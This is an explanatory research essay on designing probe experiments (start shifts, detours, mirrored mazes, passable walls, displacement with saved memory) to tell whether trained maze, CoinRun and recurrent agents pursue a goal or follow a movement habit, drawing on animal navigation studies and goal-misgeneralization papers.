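A movement habit can pass a badly designed short-cut test. In 2006 Singer and colleagues trained rats in a maze with a central platform and three arms, each leading to a box. The middle box and one of the side boxes held food. In the test the researchers closed the side arms and opened new paths from the middle box to each side box, and 15 of 20 rats took the path to the side box that had held food. Guessing would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. But as Bouchekioua and colleagues note, the correct turn in the test was the same turn that had earned food in training, so a rat that repeated it out of habit would have passed.

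Two simple rules are enough to pass the detour test in the grid above. Suppose a lamp stands over F, and an animal heads for the lamp until something stops it, then keeps its right side against the wall until it reaches the food. It runs up path 1 to the block at S and comes back down to J. There the wall on its right leads it into Z1, and it follows path 3 to the food without entering path 2, arriving nine steps after leaving the block. To an observer, it does exactly what Tolman and Honzik's rats did, but it has no map, has planned nothing, and does not know that paths 1 and 2 join.

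Hiding the goal and removing the lamp would prevent an animal from steering by either, but one that had learned to run up path 1 could still follow the wall on its right after meeting the block, and so reach path 3 without knowing how the paths join. An experimenter can detect this by building a mirror image of the maze for half the subjects. In the mirrored maze, the wall on the right leads a wall-following animal into path 2, the wrong choice, while an animal that knows how the paths join still takes path 3.

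*Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* cites Wolfgang Köhler's observation that a dog would keep pushing at a small wire fence when something it badly wanted lay just behind it, even though the dog could see the way round. A detour that first leads away from a visible goal therefore tests whether an animal can hold back from going straight at it. This ability is different from knowing where the goal is, so an animal that fails the test may still know the location well.

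## Testing a maze agent that heads for a corner

The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied in 2023 sometimes goes to the top-right corner instead of the cheese. Simply changing where the agent starts cannot show whether the corner is a place goal, because a tendency to move up and right would also take it there. Blocking the route does not work either. Both tests fail because of how the agent and its mazes differ from a rat and a cross maze.

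The agent starts every run in the bottom-left corner. At every step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image showing every wall, the mouse and the cheese. A rat at a junction has to remember what lies at the ends of the arms, but the agent can see a moved piece of cheese or a new block from the first step. It can move up, right, down or left on the screen, or do nothing, so it cannot learn an equivalent of a rat's left turn. The closest it could come to a movement habit is a direction strategy, or a looser tendency to go up and right.

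The agent also has no memory, which makes it easier to test. The same image always gives the same probabilities for the five actions, so putting the mouse on a square has the same effect as letting it walk there. Mini and colleagues therefore mapped the agent's behaviour by putting the mouse on each open square in turn. For each square they drew an arrow that combined the probability of going right minus that of going left with the probability of going up minus that of going down. One such map shows the results of a start shift to every open square in the maze. A missing arrow is ambiguous, because the agent may be likely to stay put or equally likely to go in opposite directions. The agent also doesn't learn during testing, so an experimenter can run thousands of unrewarded trials without changing its behaviour.

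### A worked example of the start shift

An invented example shows what the experimenter has to change besides the start.

Suppose the game grid is 25 by 25 squares, from (0, 0) at the bottom left to (24, 24) at the top right. In training, the maze fills the 13 by 13 squares from (0, 0) to (12, 12), and the rest of the grid is solid wall. The trained agent runs to (12, 12). It may have learned to go to that position in the image, to go to the top-right corner of any maze, or to keep going up and right.

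In the first probe, the experimenter starts the agent at (12, 0), the bottom-right corner, with an open passage along the right-hand edge. The coordinate and the corner are both straight above the agent, and an agent that tends to go up and right has a wall on its right. Every explanation predicts that the agent goes up, so the probe can't distinguish between them.

For the second probe, the experimenter enlarges the maze to fill the whole grid and starts the agent at (18, 18), which was solid wall in training. If the passages are fairly direct, an agent with a stored coordinate should go back down and left to (12, 12). An agent that heads for the corner of this maze should go to (24, 24), but so should one that tends to go up and right. The probe therefore cannot show whether the agent is heading for a place at all. If it is, the probe can show whether that place is fixed to the image or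 to the maze, much as rolling the pool showed whether a rat's place was fixed to the room or to the pool.

To separate a corner goal from an up-and-right tendency, the way to the corner has to begin in the wrong direction. For the third probe, two passages leave (18, 18):

- One goes up to (18, 20), right to (22, 20) and up to (22, 22), where it ends.
- The other goes left to (16, 18), down to (16, 16), right to (24, 16) and up to (24, 24). A side passage runs from (16, 16) left to (12, 16) and down to (12, 12).

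| What the agent has learned | Start (12, 0), training maze | Start (18, 18), direct passages | Start (18, 18), corner route begins left and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coordinate (12, 12) | Up, to (12, 12) | Back to (12, 12) | Left first, to (12, 12) |
| Go to the top-right corner of this maze | Up, to (12, 12) | To (24, 24) | Left first, to (24, 24) |
| Keep going up and right | Up, to (12, 12) | To (24, 24) | Up first, stuck at (22, 22) |

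In the third probe, each explanation predicts a different end point. An agent that gets stuck at (22, 22) might still have a corner goal but be unable to solve a maze this large, so the experimenter should also run the same maze with cheese at (24, 24). If the agent then takes the 20-step route round to the cheese, it can solve the maze, and getting stuck without the cheese counts against a corner goal.

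The agent that Mini and colleagues studied probably did not head for a stored coordinate, because its training mazes came in different sizes and the corner's coordinate varied with them. Its success in training also rules out the simplest movement rule, going up whenever possible and otherwise right. The way to the cheese often leads left or down for a while, so an agent following that rule would get stuck in a dead end.

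This argument doesn't rule out a weaker bias. An agent might recognise short dead ends from the image and, where two passages both look open, take the one that leads further up or right. It would solve most mazes but fail when the route to the corner ran left or down for a long distance. To test for this bias, the experimenter can lengthen the leftward or downward stretch from maze to maze and run each maze with and without cheese in the corner. An agent whose goal is the corner should succeed about equally often with and without cheese, whereas one with a directional bias should succeed less often without cheese as the stretch gets longer.

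On a map of arrows, only the squares where the way to the corner leads left or down can separate the goal and habit explanations, which predict the same arrow everywhere else. A score averaged over all squares can hide what the agent does there. Mini and colleagues score a path by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each step, which makes long and short paths comparable. If the probabilities along a four-step path are 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the score is about 0.73, even though the agent would probably go wrong at the one fork that tests the explanation.

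### Why a block needs a loop

The training mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares. Blocking the path from the start to the corner cuts the maze in two and leaves no detour. An agent with a corner goal and an agent with a direction strategy would both be stuck on the start side of the block.

To create a detour task, an experimenter has to add a loop to the maze. Suppose the passages of a 13 by 13 maze follow the even-numbered rows and columns. The maze then has 49 squares where passages can meet, and 84 squares that lie between neighbouring meeting points and can be open or wall. A maze without loops has exactly 48 of the 84 open. Opening any one of the other 36 creates exactly one loop.

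1. Take a maze in which the agent reaches the corner, and mark its route.
2. Open a wall square that creates a second route. Choose it so that the second route leaves the first with a step left or down.
3. Run the agent in the opened maze without a block. If it no longer reaches the corner, the opening itself has disrupted it, and the maze is no use for the test.
4. Block the original route a good way past the fork, so that the passage still looks open near the fork, and run the agent again.
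5. In another copy of the opened maze, put the block in a side passage that neither route uses. This checks that an extra piece of wall does not disrupt the agent wherever it appears.

If the original route is blocked, an agent whose goal is the corner should take the second route, even though that route begins in the wrong direction. An agent that tends to move up and right should instead run up to the block.

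Unlike Tolman and Honzik's rats, the maze agent can detect the block without running into it, so its first run counts. An agent without memory can also get stuck going back and forth between two squares if the image at each one sends it to the other. It stays stuck until a random choice takes it elsewhere. The experimenter should limit the number of steps and count runs that reach the limit separately, because the agent has not chosen either route.

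### Cheese or corner in 5,239 mazes

In their main behavioural analysis, Mini and colleagues kept the agent's start position unchanged but let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze. They then looked for maze features that predict where the agent goes. The analysis depends on the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square, since the agent has no choice between routes in them. They also discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right five-by-five block, where it was placed in training, which left 5,239.

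The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, even though it is known for ignoring the cheese. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns measurements of the maze into a probability of reaching the cheese. With three distances as inputs, it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of the mazes they had held back from the fitting, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew.

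| Distances in the formula | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without the straight line from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

The researchers put most emphasis on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which improves the prediction even when the formula includes the number of steps. Training rewards an agent for reaching the cheese quickly, which depends on the number of steps. An agent that is also influenced by straight-line distance is responding to how close the cheese looks in the picture.

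The evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese affects the agent's choice is thin. This distance is closely correlated with the number of steps to the cheese (0.886), and leaving it out of the formula lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers fitted the same formula to 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, straight-line distance had no effect or the opposite effect in four of them. They are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps, which they tested more directly. When they lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to head for it.

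The distance between the cheese and the corner was the strongest predictor of whether the mouse would go to the cheese. In all 13 networks, the mouse was less likely to go when the cheese was further from the corner. In one maze it went four squares out of its way for cheese, but in another, with the cheese further from the corner, it would not go even two squares. An experimenter who tested only one cheese position could therefore have concluded either that the mouse follows the cheese or that it ignores it.

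The formula predicts only whether the agent reached the cheese. Some runs ended at neither the cheese nor the corner, and the analysis groups these with the runs that reached the corner, so the remaining 28.6% includes both. In one maze the agent took a path towards the top right and stopped short. In another it settled towards the bottom right. In their first account, Mini and colleagues explain that they had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so they had dismissed such runs as exceptions. They later called that a mistake and described the agent's goals as "richer" than those two.

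### What the choices say about the agent's goals

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one. In a simpler explanation, the cheese would have a fixed value C and the corner a fixed value K, each multiplied by a number g just below 1 for every step the agent needs to get there. At a decision square m steps from the cheese and n steps from the corner, the agent would go for the cheese whenever C × gᵐ is greater than K × gⁿ.

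This explanation does not fit the results well. If it were right, only the number of steps would matter, but the straight-line distance to the cheese also had a small effect. A longer trip to the corner should also make the cheese more attractive, but the number of steps from the decision square to the corner, used alone, predicted the agent's choices no better than always guessing "cheese". Neither result is decisive, because the first effect is small and a regression on a single distance can miss an effect that another distance masks.

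The explanation with several goals has a different weakness. If the maze can switch the agent between goals, almost any pattern of choices will fit unless someone says beforehand which mazes favour which goal. The researchers did this for the straight line to the cheese, predicting its effect and proposing to test it before the project began. They did not do this for the distance between the decision square and the corner. In an earlier version of the analysis, that distance had the opposite effect from what they expected, and the paper leaves it out of the final formula.

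Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in eight-by-eight mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations they had not met in training. A single fixed score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs that the researchers had held back. These agents chose between objects, not between an object and a corner, so the result does not show that a single score for the cheese would predict whether an agent goes to the cheese or the corner.

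Mini and colleagues also studied the agent's internal workings. Halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, high numbers track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with those from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage, in channel 55, to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This worked best for squares near the path to the top-right corner, but putting real cheese on a square worked better.

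An early reader asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. The researchers replied that changing where the agent takes the cheese to be is part of redirecting its cheese-seeking, and that any motivation looks like ordinary computation once traced far enough. The reader's description is more cautious. Editing the channel is like moving a landmark in a rat's room. It shows that the cheese's location influences the route, but doesn't explain why the agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and past it in others.

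The analysis leaves open whether the agent heads for the corner or just tends to move up and right, because every run started at the bottom left and the researchers chose mazes by where the cheese was. Another of their experiments gives some support to the corner. They edited a maze so that its highest reachable square on the right was further up, and recorded how the numbers inside the network changed. Adding that change to the network during other runs made the agent more likely to head for the top right. They also found that a path to the extreme top right made the corner more attractive, which would not happen if the agent tended to go up and right whatever the maze looked like. However, subtracting the recorded change did not make the agent less likely to go there, which is hard to explain if the network simply stores how far up and right the agent can get.

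### Corner mazes with random starts

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built mazes that avoid some of these difficulties. They used a grid of 13 by 13 squares, with the cheese in the top-left corner for most or all of training. The mouse starts on a random square, and each free square has a 25% chance of becoming a wall. Walls placed at random leave many loops, so if one route were blocked, another would often be open.

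Even with random starts, the agent may merely tend to go up and left. Scattered blocks force such an agent into fewer long detours than winding passages would, so this tendency may get it further in these mazes than in those Mini and colleagues used.

The researchers tested the agents in mazes with the cheese away from the corner and scored each run separately for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. The corner score distinguished runs that reached the corner from runs that ended nowhere in particular. Agents that did badly on the cheese did well on the corner, so they had not simply got lost.

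They also varied the share of training mazes in which the cheese was somewhere other than the corner. With ordinary training, the agents kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10%. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough, so a share that works in one game may not be enough in another.

A small share fails because an agent that always goes to the corner loses little average reward. Suppose the reward for a maze is never more than 1, and a share *a* of the training mazes has cheese away from the corner. The agent can lose reward only in those mazes, so its average is at most *a* below the best possible. If *a* is 1%, the gap is at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can stop at such an agent.

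Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training methods that keep returning to the mazes with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward available. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice there. At a share of 1%, all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese. The strongest version, which used the true best reward for each maze, worked at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

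For one trained agent of each kind, the researchers drew a map from 122 mazes with the same walls and start but a different cheese position in each. Even some of the better agents missed the cheese when it was in particular positions. A test with only a handful of cheese positions could easily leave out these positions.

### Rotating and reflecting the maze

Turning or flipping the whole maze can also reveal a directional bias, because it changes the directions but not the difficulty. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that read the grid as text, with the goal marked, and chose one move at a time. They generated 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to mazes without loops, and ran the model ten times on each. They then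 repeated the runs on four altered versions of every grid: reflected, rotated by 90 degrees, transposed (rows exchanged with columns), and with start and goal swapped.

None of the alterations significantly changed any of the measures, including how often the model chose a best move. With this many grids, a strong preference for one screen direction would probably have shown up. There was little reason to expect one, because the model was instructed to reach the marked goal and no training had linked that goal to one corner.

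The same alterations would be more revealing for an agent trained with its cheese near the top-right corner:

- Flipping the maze over the diagonal from the start to the corner leaves both in place and exchanges up with right. A corner goal predicts the same success in both versions. An agent that favours up over right should do better in one of them.
- Flipping the maze from left to right moves cheese near the top right to the top left. An agent that follows the cheese goes to the top left, while a corner goal and an up-and-right tendency both predict the top right.
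- Swapping the mouse and a piece of cheese in the top-right corner starts the mouse in the corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. An agent that leaves the corner is going for the cheese. An agent that stays could have either a corner goal or an up-and-right tendency.

None of these separates the corner from the up-and-right tendency, which still takes a route that begins in the wrong direction.

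Rotating the whole maze also misses some influences on the agent, such as objects that rotate with the maze. Arghal and colleagues put a key in grids where it was useless because there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. In a grid with two equally short routes, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. They also ran an identical grid without a key, and the routes differed considerably.

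### An agent whose rule is readable

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes an agent that did reach a corner by a movement habit. Its policy is a decision tree, made up of short chains of yes-or-no questions about which objects are on the squares around the agent. Each chain ends in an action, so a person can read the policy directly. Marton trained the agent in DistShift, a small grid where the goal is always in the top-right corner and the pools of lava are always in the same places, and it solved the task consistently.

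The agent had learned to avoid lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which makes it follow the wall. The tree contained no rule for getting to the goal, but in the training grid the wall happened to lead there. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. According to Marton, policies that can't be read like a tree behaved the same, and the problem might have gone unnoticed without such tests.

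The agent chose its moves based on the squares around it, so "keep a gap on the left" is closer to a rat's turn than to a direction on the screen. The approach depends on being able to read the agent's tree of a few dozen questions, and nobody can read a network of 3.5 million numbers, like the one Mini and colleagues studied, in the same way. After Marton retrained the agent on random layouts, it reached the goal in the altered grids, and its new tree included questions about whether the goal was nearby.

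## Testing an agent that runs to the end of a level

The CoinRun agent raises the same question as the maze agent, but it sees much less of its surroundings. In training it ran from the left of each level to a coin beside the wall at the right-hand end, and it usually ran past the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it. Three explanations fit everything it did in training:

- Go right: it presses right and jumps over whatever is in the way. This is a direction strategy.
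- Go to the wall: it approaches the tall wall that faces left, as a rat might approach a lamp.
- Reach the end: it heads for the last point of the level, by whatever route leads there. This is a place goal.

### What the agent can see

Like the maze agent, this agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel picture at each step. According to *Procgen Benchmark*, the documentation for the games, the picture is centred on the character by default and shows only the part of the level around it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CoinRun, estimates that the best possible agent takes 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. The end of a long level is therefore out of sight most of the time.

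Langosco and colleagues' agent had a feedforward policy, so it could not head for a wall outside its picture. To finish any long level, it had to go right by default. For most of a level, agents that aim for the wall or for the end will therefore behave like one that simply goes right. A probe trial can tell these agents apart only where the picture shows the end or a clue to its location.

The agent also cannot have learned to run a fixed distance, because it has no memory for counting steps and the number of platform sections varies from level to level. It has only ever seen the end of a level from one side. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that coins never appeared in the left half of the pictures seen by a similar agent without memory.

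### The animal tests as level edits

The simplest edit is a start shift, in which the character starts at the right-hand end of the level. The experimenter must also remove the coin, or the episode will end almost at once. With the coin gone, all three explanations predict that the agent will stay where it is, so the edit doesn't help distinguish between them.

A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end wall on the left, cannot separate the three explanations if the agent stays at the boundary behind its starting point. An agent that goes right should press against that boundary. An agent that goes to the wall may stay there too, because the boundary faces left, as the end wall did in training. An agent that heads for the end may also stay there, because nothing in its first picture shows that the end is now on the left.

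If only the picture is flipped, pressing right still moves the character towards the real end of the level, although on the screen it appears to run left. An agent that goes right would press the correct button, but it would see every obstacle on the wrong side and probably die before it got far.

**Displacement.** *Procgen Benchmark* describes how to save and restore a game's state, which lets an experimenter place the character at any point that an earlier run reached. Like the maze agent, this agent has no home vector or other memory, so moving it only gives it a new starting point. In the middle of a level it sees a familiar kind of image, and all three explanations predict that it will run right.

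**Detour.** The experimenter needs a barrier too high to jump, with a route over it that starts further left. An agent that only goes right gets stuck at the barrier, while one that heads for the end of the level should turn back and take the route over.

A long detour is an unfair test for an agent with a limited view, because the agent can fail even if it is heading for the end. Suppose the picture reaches six squares to either side of the character. The barrier stands at column 50, and the step up to a ledge that crosses it is at column 35. An agent that turns back at the barrier can still see it from column 44. At column 43 the picture covers columns 37 to 49, so the barrier and the step are both out of view, and the floor seems to lead on to the right, which was always the way to go in training. The agent turns round, sees the barrier again at column 44, and can go back and forth until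 time runs out.

With the step at column 46, the barrier and the way over it both stay in view. But then the agent has to go only three squares left, which it might do by chance, since it samples each action from the policy's probabilities and a level can last 1,000 steps.

Longer detours need an agent with memory or a wider view. In a harder variant of the game, Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins over platforms, so that agents sometimes had to retrace their steps. They gave these agents a recurrent network, because exploring such levels well takes memory. A setting that shows the full level provides the wider view, but *Procgen Benchmark* advises users to change it at their own risk. *ARROW* (2026), a study of agents that learn a series of tasks, includes a version of CoinRun in which the camera does not stay centred on the character. An agent trained on the centred view would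 not have seen such pictures in training, so the experimenter would have to train a new agent with the full view, and the result would apply to that agent, not the original one.

| Edit | Go right | Go to the wall | Reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the right-hand end, coin removed | Stays there | Stays there | Stays there |
| Start in mid-level, or move the character there | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
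| Mirrored level | Stays at the start | May stay at the start | Runs left, if the picture shows where the end is |
| Short detour that begins to the left | Stuck at the barrier | Stuck, if the barrier looks like the end wall | Goes back and over |
| Passable end wall, with more floor beyond | Runs through and on | Stops at the wall or comes back to it | Runs on to the new end |

### Running through the end wall

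The last edit in the table has no counterpart in animal research, because a rat can't run through a solid wall. In a game, the experimenter can keep the wall visible, let the character pass through it, and extend the floor on the other side.

Langosco and colleagues used a passable wall to find out whether their agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall. They argued that an agent aiming for the wall should stay there, or return if it overshot. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs, and every time it ran through and kept going right. If its true chance of stopping were more than about 2.6% per run, there would be a less than 5% chance of seeing no stops in 114 runs.

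That is strong evidence against a general goal of being at the wall, but weaker evidence against a narrower rule, such as "when there is a tall wall on the right, go towards it". In training, the agent never saw the end wall on its left, so nothing taught it to turn back. An agent with the narrower rule might reach the wall, pass it, and keep going right as it does everywhere else. It would behave almost the same as an agent that simply goes right, so for most purposes the distinction does not matter.

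The experiment does not distinguish "go right" from "reach the end" if the end means the furthest point the character can reach, because an agent doing either would run through the wall to the new edge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still describes the agent as having learned to "go to the end of the level". The wall experiment contradicts this if the end means the place where levels used to end. If it means the furthest reachable point, only a detour or a similar edit could test the claim.

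Extending levels without changing the wall is easier with *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023), which adds more than 200 adjustable settings to the 16 Procgen games, including map dimensions, the number of sections and the size of the visible region. To make a wall passable, an experimenter would have to edit the game's source code.

### What the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two outputs, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic estimated become more likely. During a test, the critic has no effect on what the agent does.

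To see what the critic had learned, the researchers collected 950 pictures from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels influenced the estimates most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they caution that these maps cannot rule out that the coin had some influence.

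In training, the coin was worth 10 points, and each step of delay multiplied its value by 0.999. An accurate critic would estimate about 6.1 points when the coin was 500 steps away and 9.5 when it was 50 steps away. High estimates near the end are therefore expected, whichever feature of the picture the critic relied on. Comparing estimates with and without the coin is more informative because it shows that the estimate does not depend on the coin.

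In a typical run with the passable wall, the critic's value estimate was highest around the 35th step, when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the character kept running. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, "move right" for the actor and "move to the wall" for the critic.

The evidence about the actor is better than the evidence about the critic. The training levels had nothing beyond the wall, so the critic's lower estimates there may only reflect unfamiliar images. The mismatch is still a practical warning, because anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

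Examining the network does not remove the ambiguity in training either. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. Suppose the network's estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, and get the same total. Researchers can find out how much each contributes only by showing the network one without the other.

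### Repetitions

Another laboratory has reproduced the result with the moved coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents with a recurrent policy and a different training method, and averaged the results over ten training runs with 1,000 test episodes each. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level earned little reward when it was elsewhere. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they were mostly touching it by accident. Videos on the paper's website show the agent dodging monsters and going to the end of the level, until the episode times out with no reward.

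Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced their agent, even though the coin had always been at the end of the level.

Shah and colleagues changed only the coin's position and visibility, so their results cannot separate the three explanations, although they describe the agent's goal as reaching the end of the level. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the wall experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent studies, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues and by Brown and Young, used mazes. Brown and Young found that agents trained on one object and then on another kept some preference for features of the first. A CoinRun agent retrained with coins in random places might likewise keep some of its tendency to run right, so it would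 be worth repeating the wall experiment after retraining.

### When the agent just plays badly

The main danger with all these edits is that they make the level so unfamiliar that the agent plays badly, whatever its goal. Shah and colleagues saw this in a different environment, a three-dimensional world where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped the agent's visual input upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, so the test gave no evidence about its goal.

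Training on many levels prepares an agent for only some kinds of new levels. In Hilton and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on 100 levels finished almost all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished about 99% of new ones. But the same generator made both the training levels and the new ones, and it would never produce a mirrored level or a barrier that forces the agent back.

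A CoinRun agent has also never needed to travel far to the left while jumping over saws and enemies, so in a mirrored level, an agent that did head for the end might die at the first saw. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the original game painted the character's speed into the corner of the picture, but the Procgen version does not. An agent without memory therefore cannot read its speed directly in the Procgen version, which makes an unfamiliar jump harder to judge.

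Small details of the picture can matter too. Hilton and colleagues found that their agent's critic once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall in the background for a coin. In another case, the agent missed a landing because the platform it was jumping to had moved below the edge of the picture.

Bad play is especially easy to mistake for a direction strategy in the mirrored level and the detour, because a confused agent and an agent that goes right can both end up pressed against a wall. Failure in these tests is therefore weak evidence of a direction strategy, though success would be strong evidence against one. The passable-wall test is less ambiguous because a "go right" strategy predicts that the agent will move into unfamiliar ground, which a confused agent would be unlikely to do 114 times out of 114.

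The experimenter can reduce the problem when building the levels:

1. Make the edit from blocks and platforms that the game already uses, and keep the background the same in the edited and unedited copies.
2. Leave saws, enemies and chasms out of the edited stretch, so that the agent does not need skills it never practised.
3. Save the game shortly before the edit and start each run from there, with the character standing on the ground, so that fewer runs end before they reach the part that matters.
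4. Count deaths separately from runs in which the agent gets stuck, and check on matching levels that the agent can still play.

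## Displacing agents that have memory

Moving the maze agent or the CoinRun agent changes only the picture it receives, whereas a displaced ant still has its home vector. The displacement test therefore needs a subject that stores something about its journey, which for a trained agent requires a recurrent policy or some other form of memory.

The simulated insect in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) wanders at random for a fixed time, then flies home and circles there. The firing rates of one group of its artificial neurons encode the vector from the insect to its home, and researchers can read these rates directly. The rates return to balance as the insect approaches home and shift again as it circles. If someone moved the insect without changing the rates, it should miss home by the distance it was moved.

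In most trained recurrent policies, the internal state is a list of unlabelled numbers. Displacing the agent tests whether those numbers include a running sum of its movements.

### Moving the agent and keeping its state

Suppose an agent is on a large open floor and sees only the squares next to it. The squares are coloured in a pattern that never changes. The agent starts at (0, 0), searches for an object and earns a reward for bringing it back to the start. The object is usually at (8, 0), eight squares east, but sometimes elsewhere. The agent could find its way back by recognising the colours of the squares, by keeping a running sum of its steps, or by repeating a practised run of eight steps west.

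1. Let the agent make the outward trip, and pause the program when it picks up the object.
2. Save the whole internal state. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent network, has two lists of numbers, and the test needs both.
3. Move the agent eight squares north. Leave its internal state and the direction it faces unchanged.
4. Resume the program, and record the agent's course and the place where it stops or starts to search.
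5. Repeat the test with the object at (3, 6) and the same displacement.
6. In other runs, pause and resume without moving the agent, to check that the interruption itself has no effect.

| What controls the return | Object at (8, 0), agent moved to (8, 8) | Object at (3, 6), agent moved to (3, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| A running sum of its own steps | Ends at (0, 8) | Ends at (0, 8) |
| A practised run of eight steps west | Ends at (0, 8) | Ends at (−5, 14) |
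| The tiles | Ends at (0, 0) | Ends at (0, 0) |

If the endpoint shifts by the displacement on both trips, the agent holds its goal relative to its own movement record. As with the ants, one trip would not rule out a practised run. If the agent goes to the true start, its goal is tied to the surroundings, though it may still keep a running sum of its movements, which the tiles could have corrected.

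A course between the two predictions suggests that the agent uses both. Ants also combine the home vector with visual memories to find the nest accurately, according to *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026).

Before running the test, the experimenter should list every input to the policy. If those inputs include the agent's coordinates, the agent will receive its new position at the next step, and the test will reveal little about its memory.

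### Keeping the position and replacing the state

The reverse test leaves the agent where it is and gives it the internal state from another run. Suppose the agent has picked up the object at (8, 0), and the experimenter replaces its state with one saved at (3, 6). An agent that relies on a running sum should now go three squares west and six south, ending at (5, −6). In general, its endpoint shifts by its real position minus the position where the other state was saved. An agent that relies on the tiles should still return to (0, 0).

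The two runs should differ only in the agent's position. The agent should face the same way in both and be at the same stage of the task, because its state may also record whether it is carrying the object. A useful control is to take the replacement state from a run that reached the same square by a different route. If that changes the agent's course, its state holds more than a running sum.

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, combined both manipulations in a simulated drone. In an area 20 metres square, an LSTM policy steered the drone past ten moving aircraft towards a destination. In some runs an outside controller took over the steering for one or two seconds. Each of these runs had a matching run with the same starting conditions and random events but no interruption.

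The researchers then copied the interrupted run's memory from the moment control was handed back into the drone in the matching run, without changing that drone's position or current observation. Collisions after that point rose by 4.6%. The altered memory was therefore enough to make the flight worse, although being steered off course also made the interrupted drones fly worse.

This resembled the ant test, but the drone kept receiving observations during the interruption, including the turns it was actually making. An ant in a covered tube gets no such information. The researchers also scored collisions and completed missions, so the results do not show whether a drone with the wrong memory headed for a shifted destination.

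An experimenter could answer that question with the same simulation. The drone always received its distance from the edges of the area, but it received the direction and distance of its destination for only five steps at a time, followed by 40 steps without them (four seconds, in which it flies six metres). It could therefore remember the destination as a point in the area or as a direction and distance from itself. The experimenter could move the drone just after the destination information disappears and measure its course before the information returns.

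### How far to move the agent, and where

The displacement has to be large enough that the two predicted endpoints are further apart than endpoints usually scatter in undisturbed runs. Moving the agent at right angles to its expected course also makes the directions to the two endpoints differ, which helps if the agent stops early. The new position should be in the kind of area the agent encountered in training, with enough free space to reach either endpoint.

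Where an agent is moved to may matter as much as how far it is moved. In *StratXplore*, Gopinathan, Abu-Khalaf and colleagues (2024) "kidnapped" agents that follow written directions through buildings, moving them to a new position partway through a route. They compared agents with different kinds of memory, two of which appear here.

| Where the agent was put | Recurrent memory, change in success (from 63%) | Memory in the form of a graph of places, change in success (from 72%) |
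|---|---|---|
| A place it had already visited | −9 points | −7 points |
| A place on the correct route | −6 points | +2 points |
| Within three moves of its current path | −12 points | −3 points |
| A random place near the route | −30 points | −22 points |

The agent with recurrent memory did worse when it was moved along the correct route, even though this took it closer to its goal. Gopinathan and colleagues suggest that displaced agents may keep repeating their earlier actions, which would be a movement habit. Success rates cannot confirm this, because an agent that heads for a shifted goal also fails, so the experimenter needs to see the path, as with the ants.

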